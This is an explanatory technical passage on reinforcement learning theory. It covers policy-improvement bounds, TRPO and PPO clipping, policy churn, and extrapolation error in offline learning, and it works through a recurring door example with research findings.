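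The proof considers the first time the agent takes an action from π′. Before then, it has followed π, so it visits states with the same probabilities as under π, and the old average is correct. The probability that the agent has not yet used π′ by step t is (1−α)^t. Once it has used π′, it could be in any state, and the average advantage of π′'s choices there may be up to 2ε below the prediction. Multiplying this shortfall by α and by the probability that the agent has already used π′, then summing over all steps with discounting, gives the second term in the brackets.

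The bound guarantees improvement only for very small steps. Suppose γ = 0.9, A = 0.1 and ε = 1. The bracket is positive only if 0.1 > 1.8α/(0.1 + 0.9α), which requires α to be below about 0.006. The guaranteed gain is largest when α is about 0.003, and even then it is only 0.0014. For a complete switch to π′, the bound allows a loss of up to 17.

In many problems, much larger steps would be safe. In the door example, the bound guarantees improvement only for α below about 0.2%, but the return rises for any α up to 43%. The bound is low because it must hold in every environment. Kakade and Langford state that in one two-state problem the gain is exactly as small as the bound allows.

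Steady improvement also does not ensure a good final policy. The algorithm stops when it cannot find a proposal with a large enough policy advantage, and the policy advantage gives little weight to states the current policy rarely visits. Kakade and Langford therefore assume that the learner can start episodes from a wide range of states, ideally including those an optimal policy would visit.

*Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (Scherrer, 2014) compares the guarantees of conservative and ordinary approximate policy iteration. The conservative method's guarantee can be arbitrarily better, but the method needs many more rounds. If e is the error in each greedy step, the number of rounds grows like 1/e² instead of log(1/e). For an error of 0.01, ignoring constant factors, that means 10,000 rounds instead of about 5.

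Scherrer also analysed a variant of Policy Search by Dynamic Programming that avoids stale values altogether. It keeps every policy it has produced and runs them from newest to oldest, so the newest policy chooses the first action, the one before it chooses the second, and so on. The learner chose the newest policy using the values of exactly this sequence of older policies, so those values still apply after the update. The method has a guarantee similar to that of conservative policy iteration and needs about as few rounds as the ordinary method, but it uses more memory with every round.

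### Limits on each update: TRPO and PPO

Mixtures of policies are awkward to use with neural networks, because each update adds another network to the mixture. Schulman, Levine and colleagues extended the bound to any two policies. Let L be the return predicted from the old policy's visits and advantages. Then

return of π′ ≥ L − C × (largest KL divergence in any state), where C = 4γε/(1−γ)².

In this formula, ε is the largest advantage of any action, ignoring sign. The KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero if they are identical. Changing the probabilities of two actions from 50:50 to 60:40 gives a KL divergence of about 0.02.

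If γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, then C is 39,600, so a change of this size in a single state gives a penalty of about 800. The predicted gain cannot exceed 100 in such a problem, so the bound does not guarantee that an ordinary update improves the policy. Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that following the bound would make the steps very small.

Their practical algorithm, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), replaces the penalty with a limit. It maximises the predicted return while keeping the KL divergence between the old and new policies below a value the user chooses. Since checking every state is impractical, TRPO limits the average divergence over the states in the data. In their experiments on simulated robots and Atari games, the return usually rose steadily with little tuning.

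The average limit weakens the guarantee. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) shows that it bounds how much worse an update can make the policy but does not ensure an improvement. A policy can change greatly in a rarely visited state without changing the average KL divergence much. In the example where the old policy opens the door 1% of the time, halving the probability of y at D would add only about 0.006 to the average.

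TRPO also needs a lot of computation at each step. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced a simpler method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO collects a batch of data with the current policy, estimates the advantages, and makes several passes over the same batch. With each pass, the policy moves further from the one that collected the data, while the advantage estimates stay the same.

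PPO discourages large policy changes by clipping. For each action in the batch, it computes the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. If the action has a positive advantage, the training objective stops rising once this ratio exceeds a limit, typically 1.2. For example, if the old policy picks y 20% of the time, raising y's probability above 24% does not increase the objective further. If the action has a negative advantage, the objective stops rising once the ratio falls below 0.8. Clipping does not apply when a probability has moved in the wrong direction, so training can still correct the mistake.

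Schulman, Wolski and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, scoring a random policy as 0 and the best result as 1. PPO scored 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it. Without clipping, the policy for one of the robots became much worse than random. Versions that replaced clipping with a penalty on the KL divergence scored between 0.62 and 0.74. Reusing the same advantages clearly required some limit on changes to the policy.

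Even with clipping, the ratios can exceed the limits. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, found ratios above 4 on almost all their tasks, although the limit was 1.2. Clipping removes an action's own contribution to the update, but because all actions share the same network, updates for other actions can still move its ratio further past the limit. The conditions for this held in 25% to 45% of the samples they examined.

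Keeping the ratios within the limits would not bound the KL divergence either, since each ratio covers only the action the agent took. Suppose the old probabilities of three actions are 20%, 40% and 40%, and the agent took the first. If the new probabilities are 20%, 80% and 0%, the ratio for the first action is 1, but the KL divergence is infinite. Wang and colleagues modified PPO to check the KL divergence directly and reverse updates that go too far, which improved final performance and learning speed.

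Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, add that clipping has no effect on the first step of each update, when all the ratios equal 1, so the size of that step depends on the learning rate and the shape of the objective. In well-tuned runs with a simulated humanoid, PPO kept the average KL divergence small even though its largest ratios repeatedly exceeded the clipping limit. They also found that details of the standard PPO code, such as reward scaling and a gradually decreasing learning rate, affected performance more than the choice between PPO and TRPO. PPO's success is therefore weak evidence that clipping keeps old advantages usable.

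Clipping still has some theoretical support. According to *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024), the clipped objective does not define a formal trust region, but it has improvement guarantees under a more general theory called mirror learning. Researchers also continue to build on the original bound. For example, *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a training method for language models from it.

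### Policies change faster than expected

Deep Q-learning has no such limit on its updates. Its policy is greedy, so a tiny change in two estimates can move all the probability from one action to another. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often this happens in two agents trained on 15 Atari games. A single update changed the network's preferred action in about 9% of states for one agent and 6% for the other.

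They also asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take for the preferred action to change in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000, but the measured number was about one. Over a typical run of ten million updates, the agent's preferred action changes about a million times in the average state.

Most of these changes are not improvements. Late in training, when scores had levelled off, the preferred action still changed in about 5% of states per update. Schaul and colleagues ruled out shifting data and bootstrapping as explanations, because the changes continued when they fixed the data distribution and when they trained on observed returns instead of bootstrapped targets. The changes became much less frequent when a linear function replaced the deep network, which suggests that each update to a deep network, based on a few dozen transitions, alters its estimates in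 many unrelated states.

Switching the preferred action changes the values little if the two actions are almost equally good, and churn was more common where the estimated values were close together. Churn can also help the agent explore. On many games, agents learned well without deliberately random actions, but their performance often collapsed when they also had to act with an older copy of their network, which changes much less often. However, the bounds above guarantee little for an agent with this much churn, because they depend on the policy changing only slightly in each state.

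### Accurate values and the worst policy

A learner can also have perfect values for every state it visits and still end up with the worst available policy. Young and Sutton (2020) give a simple example in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*. The agent's only choice is at the start, where it goes left through states B and D or right through states C and E. The first move gives no reward, and there is no discounting. The left path then gives +1 and −1, for a return of 0, and the right path gives −1 and +3, for a return of 2.

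The learner has too few weights to store every value separately, so B and E share one estimate, and C and D share another. The learner fits these estimates to the states its current policy visits, then picks the direction whose first state has the higher estimate.

| State | True value | Estimate when the policy goes right | Estimate when the policy goes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (first on the left) | 0 | 3 | 0 |
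| D (second on the left) | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| C (first on the right) | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| E (second on the right) | 3 | 3 | 0 |

When the policy goes right, the estimates for C and E are exactly correct. But B shares its estimate with E, so going left appears to be worth 3, and the learner switches. When the policy goes left, the estimates for B and D are exactly correct, and C now appears to be worth −1, so the learner never switches back. It earns 0 instead of 2.

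With the rewards in a different order, the same learner switches direction every round. In a third arrangement, it keeps whichever direction it starts with. This happens because the learner fits its estimates to the states its policy visits but uses them to compare states the policy does not visit. None of this requires bootstrapping, unlike the delusional bias that Lu and colleagues found in Q-learning.

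Young and Sutton also ran Q-learning and two actor-critic methods on the worst-case example, 30 times each, and all three consistently converged to the worse path. They then tried deep Q-learning on a similar problem. A network with two hidden units was too small to represent all the values and usually settled on the worse path, while one with four units eventually learned the better one. A larger network can remove the problem in a small environment, but in a complex one even a large network may not represent every state accurately.

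One response is to change how the learner evaluates its policy. In *Reliable Critics*, Eshwar, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) propose Reliable Policy Iteration, which ensures that old values are never too high, as in the exact case. The learner raises its estimates as far as it can instead of looking for the most accurate ones. No estimate may fall below its previous value or exceed its own Bellman target, r(s,a) + γE[Q(s′,a′)].

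The second condition prevents overestimation. If every estimate is at most its target, replacing the estimates with their targets cannot lower them. Repeating this leads to the policy's true values, so the original estimates cannot exceed them. Eshwar and colleagues prove that the estimates never fall and never exceed the true values, even if the approximator cannot represent every value. The policy may get worse for a while, but its true values cannot drop below the estimates. However, the estimates may remain far too low if the approximator cannot represent higher estimates that meet both conditions.

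The exact method needs a known environment and a condition for every state and action. A practical version replaces the conditions with penalties on sampled transitions, but its guarantee has not been proved. On CartPole, a small task in which the agent balances a pole, its estimates stayed below the measured returns for 99% of training, compared with 23% for deep Q-learning and 47% for PPO. It and PPO each solved the task in about 15,000 steps, while deep Q-learning took about 30,000. It has not yet been tested on larger benchmarks such as Atari.

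### When a random policy's values are good enough

Old values can also be very inaccurate for the new policy and still identify the best actions, because a greedy choice depends only on how the values rank the actions. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) investigated how often this happens, using the values of a policy that picks every action with equal probability.

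They assembled 155 environments from common benchmarks: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen collection of video games, and 33 small grid worlds. A program listed every state and transition in each one, so they could calculate the random policy's values exactly. They then checked whether acting greedily on these values was optimal, and whether PPO found an optimal policy within five million steps.

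| | PPO succeeded | PPO failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy on random values is optimal | 80 | 24 | 104 |
| Greedy on random values is not optimal | 15 | 36 | 51 |
| Total | 95 | 60 | 155 |

A single improvement on the random policy's values was enough in two-thirds of the environments, including 80 of the 95 that PPO solved. PPO succeeded in 77% of the environments where one improvement was enough, but in only 29% of the others. Many problems that deep reinforcement learning can solve therefore do not seem to require accurate values for each successive policy.

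The door problem does not have this property. A random policy picks x and y equally often, so D is worth 5 and the door is worth 4.5, less than the 5 for "safe". The learner can solve the problem by looking one decision further ahead. If it assumes that it will take the better action at D, and uses the random policy's values only after that, the door is worth 9.

The effective horizon measures how much of this planning an environment requires. It is based on an algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy. To choose an action, the algorithm tries every possible sequence of the next k actions m times, each time following the sequence with random actions until the episode ends. It then takes the first action of the sequence with the highest average return, and repeats the process at the next time step.

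With N actions, each decision takes N^k × m episodes. The effective horizon H is the number for which N^H equals this total, using the k and m that need the fewest episodes to reliably find an optimal action. For example, with four actions, k = 2 and m = 64, each decision takes 4² × 64 = 1,024 episodes, which is 4⁵, so the effective horizon is 5. In the worst case, a learner would have to try nearly every sequence of actions for the whole episode, or about 4¹⁰⁰ sequences if the episode has 100 steps.

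So a small H can explain why random exploration works in a long task. Laidlaw and colleagues found that bounds based on the effective horizon were better than earlier bounds at predicting how much data PPO and deep Q-learning needed. In more than half of the environments, their simple algorithm also found an optimal policy in fewer steps than deep Q-learning did.

All 155 environments are deterministic, so an action in a given state always has the same result. This makes learning easier, because a fixed list of actions can be optimal and the learner never has to generalise to unfamiliar states. The episodes are also fairly short, between 10 and 200 steps, in some cases because longer ones would have too many states to list.

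*The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) removed the first restriction. The researchers added randomness to the same environments by giving each step a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. In more than half of these environments, acting greedily on the random policy's values still achieved at least 95% of the best possible return. Their version of the effective horizon also depends on the gap between the best and second-best actions, since a smaller gap requires more precise estimates.

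They also developed a learning algorithm, SQIRL, that estimates the random policy's values with a neural network and then looks a few steps ahead. SQIRL found an optimal policy in 85% of the environments where both PPO and deep Q-learning did, and in none where both failed. This suggests that all three benefit from the same property of the environments, although SQIRL failed in some that PPO or deep Q-learning solved.

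SQIRL collects new data for every decision it learns. In each episode, it follows the policy learned so far until it reaches that decision and then acts at random, so its data includes the states that policy reaches and a range of actions in them. One-step offline methods also use an old policy's values to improve the policy once, but they are limited to the states and actions in the behaviour policy's data.

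## Why recorded data gives wrong values for a changed policy

A learner with only recorded data has to estimate values for actions that the behaviour policy β may never have taken. These estimates become part of the training targets for earlier actions, so an error in one can also make the values of well-covered actions inaccurate.

### One training update

Suppose the learner draws a transition (s, a, r, s′) from the dataset and updates its estimate of Q(s,a) for a new policy π. The target is

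r + γQ(s′,a′), with a′ drawn from π.

The dataset supplies s, a, r and s′, but the learner must use its current estimate of the value of a′ in s′. If β often took a′ in s′, the learner has trained this estimate on other transitions. If β never took it, the estimate depends entirely on how the network generalises from other states and actions.

Using β's recorded next action instead would give β's values, not π's.

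Even data from π itself may not cover every action whose value is needed. *MAD-TD* (Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues, 2024) describes a replay buffer with good coverage of both an old policy and a new one. The new policy's actions appear only in the states it visited. A transition from the old policy may end in a state the new policy did not visit, but its target still depends on the value of the new policy's action there.

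### An untried action behind the door

In the door example, suppose D has a third action, z, which β never took. Taking z gives a reward of −10 and ends the episode. The learner has no record of this, and its network estimates the value of z at 12, perhaps because similar actions gave high rewards in other states. Its estimates for x and y are correct.

The improved policy picks z at D because 12 is more than 10. The target for the door is therefore 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which is more than the 5 for "safe", so the policy also opens the door.

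| Action | Records in the data | Estimate | True value under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" at S | many | 5 | 5 |
| "Door" at S | many | 10.8 | −9 |
| x at D | many | 0 | 0 |
| y at D | some | 10 | 10 |
| z at D | none | 12 | −10 |

The learner estimates a return of 10.8 but gets −9. Picking y would have given it 9. Even β, which chose between "safe" and "door" with equal probability, got 3.4.

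The error has spread from z, which has no data, to the door, which has plenty. More records of the door would not correct it, because each one produces the same target of 10.8. The training loss does not reveal the error either, because the network's estimate for the door matches its target exactly. If another door leads to S, its estimate will be 0.9 × 10.8 = 9.72, although its true value is −8.1. The error shrinks only by a factor of γ with each step back.

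### Why policy improvement selects overestimates

The estimate for z could just as easily have been too low. If the network had estimated −30, the new policy would have picked y, and the target for the door would have been 9, the correct value. Underestimating an action does harm only if the agent should have taken it.

Choosing the highest estimate therefore favours actions whose values are overestimated. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate will be about 1.5 on average. With 100 actions, it will be about 2.5. Estimates for actions with little data usually have larger errors, so the highest estimate often belongs to one of these actions.

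Q-learning takes this maximum directly. An actor-critic method approaches it gradually, because training moves the actor towards the actions with the highest critic values. Levine and colleagues point out that a policy of either kind will learn to produce actions with wrongly high values if it can.

Taking a maximum over noisy estimates causes overestimation in online Q-learning too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a fixed dataset adds a second problem, because the selected action may be missing from the data.

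### Action shift and state shift

Levine and colleagues distinguish two forms of distribution shift. Action shift is a difference between the actions that π and β choose in the same state. It corrupts training because the targets contain values for π's actions. State shift is a difference in how often the two policies reach each state. It doesn't affect training in the methods described so far, which evaluate only states from the dataset, but it matters once the agent starts acting.

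Choosing z at D is an example of action shift. To add state shift, suppose z leads to a new state, E, instead of ending the episode. No transition in the data ends in E, so no training target includes a value for it. But an agent that picks z will reach E and have to choose its next action without any relevant data.

State shift can make a policy perform badly even if the learner uses no value estimates. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with behaviour cloning on a dataset that gives the best action for every state it contains. If the cloned policy errs with probability ε in states like those in the data, and an episode lasts H steps, the expected number of mistakes can grow in proportion to H²ε. If the learner could instead collect states with its own policy and get the correct actions for them, the number would grow only in proportion to Hε.

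Ignoring constants, with ε = 0.1% and H = 100, that is 10 mistakes per episode compared with 0.1. The difference arises because a single mistake can take the agent to an unfamiliar state, where it may keep making mistakes until the episode ends.

### Extrapolation error and its causes

In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) introduced the term extrapolation error for unrealistic value estimates of state-action pairs that the data does not contain. They trace it to a mismatch between the pairs in the dataset and those the current policy would visit, and they describe three related causes:

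- Absent data: the dataset contains nothing close to the pair, as with z. The estimate may then be arbitrarily bad.
- Model bias: the dataset contains the pair, but too few times to show how often each outcome occurs. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of earning 100, so it is worth 10. If the data contains three attempts and one of them succeeded, the learner will value the action at about 33.
- Training mismatch: the learner usually draws transitions uniformly, so it fits the pairs that β visited most. Its estimates may be poor for pairs that π prefers, even if the data includes them. Giving those pairs more weight helps only if they are there.

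Neural networks make the problem worse, but it also occurs when a table stores every value separately. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, with such a table, Q-learning on a fixed dataset converges to the optimal values of a different environment. In that environment, the transition probabilities equal the frequencies in the data, and any action missing from the data ends the episode with a reward equal to its initial estimate. If z is missing from the data and its estimate starts at 12, its value stays at 12 however long training continues.

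They also derive an equation for the error that resembles the Bellman equation. If the environment has no randomness, the error for a recorded pair is γ times the error for the pair that follows it under π. The error for z, its true value minus its estimate, is −10 − 12 = −22, so the error for the door is 0.9 × (−22) = −19.8. This equals the door's true value of −9 minus its estimate of 10.8. In a random environment, the equation has another term for the difference between the recorded frequencies and the true probabilities.

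In an environment without randomness, a policy that takes only recorded actions has no extrapolation error. Batch-constrained Q-learning is based on this result and reduces this error by keeping the policy close to the actions in the data.

### Three datasets for one robot

Fujimoto and colleagues then tested how much extrapolation error matters in practice. They used Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic method for continuous actions. In each experiment, one DDPG agent controlled the robot and produced the data, and a second learned from that data and controlled the robot only for evaluation.

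| Dataset | How the first agent produced it | Return of the second agent | Value estimates of the second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | Trained for a million steps with a lot of random noise in its actions; the dataset contains every transition | Well below that of the first agent | Highly unstable |
| Concurrent | Trained for a million steps with less noise, while the second agent learned from the same buffer | Well below that of the first agent in every trial | Diverged, while the first agent's stayed stable |
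| Imitation | Acted as a fully trained expert for a million steps | Failed to learn | Diverged rapidly |

The second agent did poorly even on the final-buffer dataset, which should have been the easiest because the noise produced a wide variety of states and actions. So variety alone was not enough to keep the agent's estimates accurate.

The concurrent experiment is the most informative because both agents ran the same algorithm on the same data. They started with different networks, and only the first agent chose the actions. When the first agent overrated an action, it tried that action and recorded the result. It had no reason to try the other actions that the second agent overrated.

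The expert data gave the worst results, although it contained the best behaviour. An expert rarely takes bad actions, so its records contain little evidence that they are bad. The second agent overestimated the values of actions that the expert would not have taken, so it soon began to choose them. Behaviour cloning did better than any other method on this dataset.

Ordinary off-policy methods can sometimes learn from recorded data. If β chooses uniformly at random, every action has some data, and Levine and colleagues report that standard actor-critic methods can then perform very well. They also describe a Q-learning system that learned to grasp objects from about 500,000 recorded robot attempts, though further practice improved it considerably.

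But more data does not reliably fix the problem. In another experiment they reproduce, an actor-critic agent learned to control HalfCheetah from recorded data. Its return rose, then fell sharply as training continued, and adding data generally did not prevent the fall. More data should have reduced ordinary overfitting, so they attribute the fall to increasingly inaccurate targets.

### Tandem learning

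The concurrent experiment did not show which part of the learning process was responsible. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) turned that experiment into a general method for identifying the cause. They took the idea from a 1963 psychology experiment in which two young animals received the same visual input, but only one controlled the movement. Only that animal developed adequate vision.

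In tandem learning, an active agent plays a game and learns from its own experience. A passive agent, with a separately initialised network, trains on the same batches in the same order. Both use Double DQN, a version of deep Q-learning that reduces overestimation by choosing the next action with one network and evaluating it with another. The active agent played each of 57 Atari games for 200 million steps, and the researchers regularly tested both agents.

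The passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from data that was good enough for the active agent. After 100 million steps, the two networks preferred different actions in more than 75% of the states in the data, on average. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network also greatly overestimated some values, and the overestimation grew during training. Passive agents did badly in many more games than that, so large overestimates cannot fully explain the failure. Even a slight overestimate of a rarely tried action can change what the agent does.

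Ostrovski and colleagues considered three possible causes: bootstrapping, the data distribution, and function approximation (the use of a network that generalises between states and actions). They varied these separately, mostly on four games:

| Change | Effect on the passive agent |
|---|---|
| It trains on targets computed by the active agent's networks | No overestimation relative to the active agent, but most of the performance gap remains |
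| The active agent takes more random actions | It comes closer to the active agent |
| It draws on a larger replay buffer | It falls behind more slowly |
| It makes more updates on the same data | It does worse |
| It shares all the active network's layers except the last | The gap disappears |
| It collects 10–20% of its own training data | The gap shrinks substantially |
| It collects 50% of its own training data | The gap disappears |

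Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that the problem arises because a flexible network generalises wrongly about actions with little data, and that bootstrapping only amplifies it.

If the learner in the door example were given the correct target for the door, no error from z would reach the door's value. The network could still output 12 for z itself, and an agent that arrived at D would then choose z. Correct targets for recorded actions therefore keep an overestimate from making earlier values too high, but they don't keep the agent from choosing the overrated action.

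In small control tasks, wider networks reduced the gap and deeper ones increased it. The researchers suggest that wide networks can keep their estimates for common and rare actions more separate, while deep ones may generalise too broadly.

#### Starting from a good policy

The two agents in the basic experiment start with different networks, so small early differences might explain why they diverge. To rule this out, Ostrovski and colleagues trained a single agent for part of the usual time and then split it into two identical copies. The active copy stopped learning but kept playing, while the passive copy continued to train on the resulting data.

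The passive agent's performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games, even though it started with a good policy and its data came from exactly that policy, which should be a nearly ideal setup. Freezing the replay buffer instead, which preserved data from several recent policies, led to a slower decline.

A good fixed policy provides very little data on the actions it does not prefer, because it takes them only in occasional random moves. Each update can still change the estimates for those actions, because the network generalises. Schaul and colleagues found that a single update often changes a deep network's preferred action, which suggests how quickly this could alter the policy. An active agent would find out if the newly preferred actions were bad by trying them, which the passive agent never does.

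The decline did not depend on the maximum in the Q-learning target. Repeat experiments used SARSA, whose target has no maximum, and a network trained on complete returns, without bootstrapping. In both cases the network evaluated the recorded behaviour well but made large errors on unusual actions, and acting greedily on its values led to the same collapse.

From these results they conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed distribution of data without strong regularisation or other built-in constraints. The evidence for such a broad claim is limited, since it comes mainly from one family of algorithms playing video games. They also acknowledge earlier work that achieved strong offline results on Atari using all 200 million transitions from an agent's training. Their own standard buffer held only the most recent million.

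### Does fresh data correct the errors?

A common reply is that such errors are harmless if the agent can keep collecting data. In the door example, an agent that overrates z will go through the door and try z. If it stores each value separately and replaces the old estimate with each new target, its estimate for z drops to −10 after one attempt. The next time the agent replays a record of the door, the target is 0.9 × 10 = 9, which makes both values correct.

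In *DisCor*, Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020) call this process corrective feedback. It works well when each episode has only one decision, because the observed reward is then the whole target.

With longer episodes and bootstrapping, the agent may update a state-action pair before it has corrected the estimate that the pair's target depends on. The door's target stays at 10.8 until the agent corrects z, so replaying the door before then doesn't improve its estimate. When a table stores the values, this only causes a delay. When states share weights, updates towards wrong targets can also spoil estimates that were correct.

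Kumar and colleagues show this in a tree with seven states. The root has two actions, each leading to a different middle state, and each middle state has two actions, each leading to a different leaf. Every action at a leaf ends the episode with a reward, so the leaves are the only states where the targets are actual rewards. But while every episode passes through the root, it reaches only one of the four leaves, so most leaves receive little data.

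The network in this example divides the states into two groups and generalises within each group, so an update to one state also changes the estimates for others in its group. The root and the middle states receive many updates towards targets based on inaccurate leaf values, and these updates alter estimates at other states, including some that were correct. The values never converge, although the agent collects new data throughout. If the agent instead updates the leaves first, then the middle states and then the root, it makes few errors and the values converge after a few rounds.

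They also prove a worst-case result for a family of problems with 2^H states. Even if the approximator can represent the optimal values almost perfectly, Q-learning on the agent's own data may need a number of rounds proportional to γ^(−H), if it converges at all. With γ = 0.9, γ^(−H) is about 190 when H = 50 and about 38,000 when H = 100. The result also holds when the agent learns from a replay buffer of all its past data.

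To see whether this happens outside specially constructed examples, they trained networks on small problems whose optimal values they could calculate. They gave the learner every transition and varied only the weight on each. When the weights were based on how often the current policy visited each transition, the average error fell quickly, then levelled off well above zero, although the network was large enough to do better. With a replay buffer, the learner got stuck less often, but its errors sometimes rose suddenly and its return fell.

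In one comparison in the DisCor paper, errors in the states the policy visited most shrank when the targets were true values but grew for long periods when the targets were bootstrapped. The paper's algorithm, also called DisCor, gives less weight to transitions whose targets are likely to be wrong. On several simulated robot tasks, its final success rate was about 50% higher than that of the standard method it modified.

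These findings don't necessarily conflict with the tandem experiments, in which collecting half of its own data removed the passive agent's disadvantage. Those experiments compared the passive agent with an active one, whose values may also have been wrong. Interaction can therefore close the gap between the two agents without making either agent's estimates accurate.

Action shift also affects agents that are still collecting data. Voelcker and colleagues measured the value error that remained in an agent with common safeguards against overestimation as it learned to make a simulated dog walk. They set aside 5% of its transitions for testing. They then returned the simulator to the states in those transitions, took the current policy's action instead of the recorded one, and observed the result. The value estimates were most accurate for the training data, less accurate for the recorded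 actions they had set aside, and least accurate for the current policy's actions.

Overestimation also increased when the agent made 8 or 16 updates for each new transition instead of one. New data kept the values from diverging permanently, but severe early overestimates took a long time to fade.

Underestimates can also persist. Some offline methods deliberately lower the values of actions outside the data. *RankQ* (2026) notes that if an agent trained this way later starts collecting data, it usually needs many updates to correct these low values, even after it has tried those actions.

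### What newer work has confirmed and revised

The Hopper and tandem experiments, from 2019 and 2021, both used methods that learn values directly from transitions. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tandem experiment with DreamerV3 on 31 robotics and game tasks. DreamerV3 first learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and then trains its policy on sequences of events that the model generates.

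One offline agent trained on the same batches as the active agent, in the same order, and another could use the complete buffer from the start. Both generally did worse than the active agent, although in some tasks the one with the complete buffer learned faster or did just as well. In a simple maze, only the active agent reached the goal. The places along its route appeared in the buffer a median of 650 times, compared with 54.5 and 37 for the two offline agents' routes. The offline agents had therefore gone into areas with much less data.

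This confirms the tandem effect for another kind of algorithm but qualifies the distinction between action shift and state shift. A world model can generate states that are not in the dataset, so state shift can distort training as well as deployment. If the model wrongly predicts a high reward in an unfamiliar area, the policy learns to go there. Chen and colleagues found that the world model was not the only cause, because offline agents given the active agent's world model still did worse, by an amount that varied greatly between tasks.

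A small amount of new data was again enough to restore performance. Adding about 10% self-generated data brought the offline agent up to the level of the active one. A version that collected data only when its world model became inaccurate needed about 6% on average. This figure excludes the regular test episodes used to detect the inaccuracy, so the total amount of interaction was larger.

Chen and colleagues also confirmed that agents can learn poorly from expert data. Agents trained only on the later, more skilled half of the active agent's experience did worse than agents trained on all of it. Adding exploratory data helped, but exploratory data alone was poor for learning difficult tasks because much of it had little to do with the goal.

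In *Robo-ValueRL*, Xia, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem with physical robots, where a policy trained offline may, once in use, reach states and actions that its training data covers poorly, making its value estimates unreliable. They trained robots to insert computer chips and take apart blocks, using 240 hours of recorded data and more than 3,000 later attempts. Performance was better when value estimates were more reliable. This is indirect evidence about extrapolation error, because their value estimator learns from labels of task progress and does not bootstrap from untried actions.

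Recent papers disagree about how much of the difficulty comes from errors in the values. *SMAC* (2026) calls these errors the main problem that offline methods try to overcome. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also start from the problem that the learner overestimates the values of next actions and has no new data to correct them. But *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) found that performance often depends more on how the learner derives a policy from its values, and on how well that policy generalises to the states it encounters when used.

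The two positions are partly compatible. The Hopper and tandem experiments applied ordinary online algorithms to recorded data, while the 2024 study compared offline learning algorithms. Once an algorithm limits the errors from untried actions, state shift may become the larger remaining problem. Better values are still useful, and the study recommends collecting higher-coverage data to train them when possible.

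## How much data is needed to evaluate a new policy

A learner that uses only complete recorded returns, with no bootstrapping, doesn't have to guess the values of untried actions. But the policy β produced those returns, so the learner has to reweight them to estimate the value of a new policy.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling multiplies each recorded return by a weight: the probability of that trajectory under the new policy π, divided by its probability under β. The environment's own probabilities cancel, which leaves one ratio for each action:

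weight = π(a₀|s₀)/β(a₀|s₀) × π(a₁|s₁)/β(a₁|s₁) × …

The average weighted return is an unbiased estimate of π's return, provided that β sometimes takes every action π might take.

In the door example, β chooses "safe" and "door" equally often and picks y 20% of the time at D. If the new policy always opens the door and picks y, a recorded trajectory with those actions has a weight of (1/0.5) × (1/0.2) = 10, and every other trajectory has a weight of zero. One trajectory in ten matches, with a return of 9, so the average is 0.1 × 10 × 9 = 9, which is correct. If the new policy picks the untried action z instead, no trajectory matches, so the estimate is 0, although the true return is −9.

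The ratios multiply because the return depends on every later choice. Suppose the new policy is deterministic and agrees with each recorded action half the time. Then only about one trajectory in a million (2²⁰) matches it for 20 steps. A dataset of 10,000 trajectories has about a 1% chance of containing even one match. The estimate is therefore almost always 0, and when there is a match, it is usually about 105 times the return of the matching trajectory. These errors would average out over many datasets, but the learner has only one.

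In their survey *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, Jiang and Xie (2025) explain that the number of trajectories needed for a guarantee generally grows like c^H, where c is the largest possible ratio for a single action and H is the number of steps. Standard refinements, such as normalising the weights, do little to reduce this growth. Importance sampling works well when there is only one decision, as with the website adverts, or when the two policies are very similar. If no ratio exceeds 1.05, for example, the product over 20 steps is at most 2.7.

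### Coverage of states and actions

Jiang and Xie use a simple problem to show that importance sampling can waste data. The problem has one state and two actions, both of which lead back to that state, and β chooses between them at random. A thousand trajectories of 20 steps contain about 10,000 records of each action, enough to estimate both rewards and therefore the return of any policy. Importance sampling would still need about a million trajectories to evaluate a deterministic policy, because it treats every sequence of 20 actions as a separate case.

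Bootstrapping avoids the product because the Bellman equation links each action's value only to the value of the next action. The basic offline version, fitted Q-evaluation, starts with any guess at the values, computes π's bootstrapped target for every record, fits a new function to these targets by regression, and repeats. Each record is useful regardless of what β did before or after it.

An exact formula shows what this method needs instead. Let the Bellman error of a state-action pair be its estimated value minus its average target. Then

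estimated return − true return = Σ γ^t E[Bellman error at (s_t,a_t)], over t = 0, 1, 2, …, with states and actions drawn from π.

For the policy that picks the untried action z, the Bellman error at the door is zero, and all of the overestimate comes from the error at z, one step later. Training reduces the Bellman errors of pairs in the data, but the formula adds up the errors of pairs that π visits.

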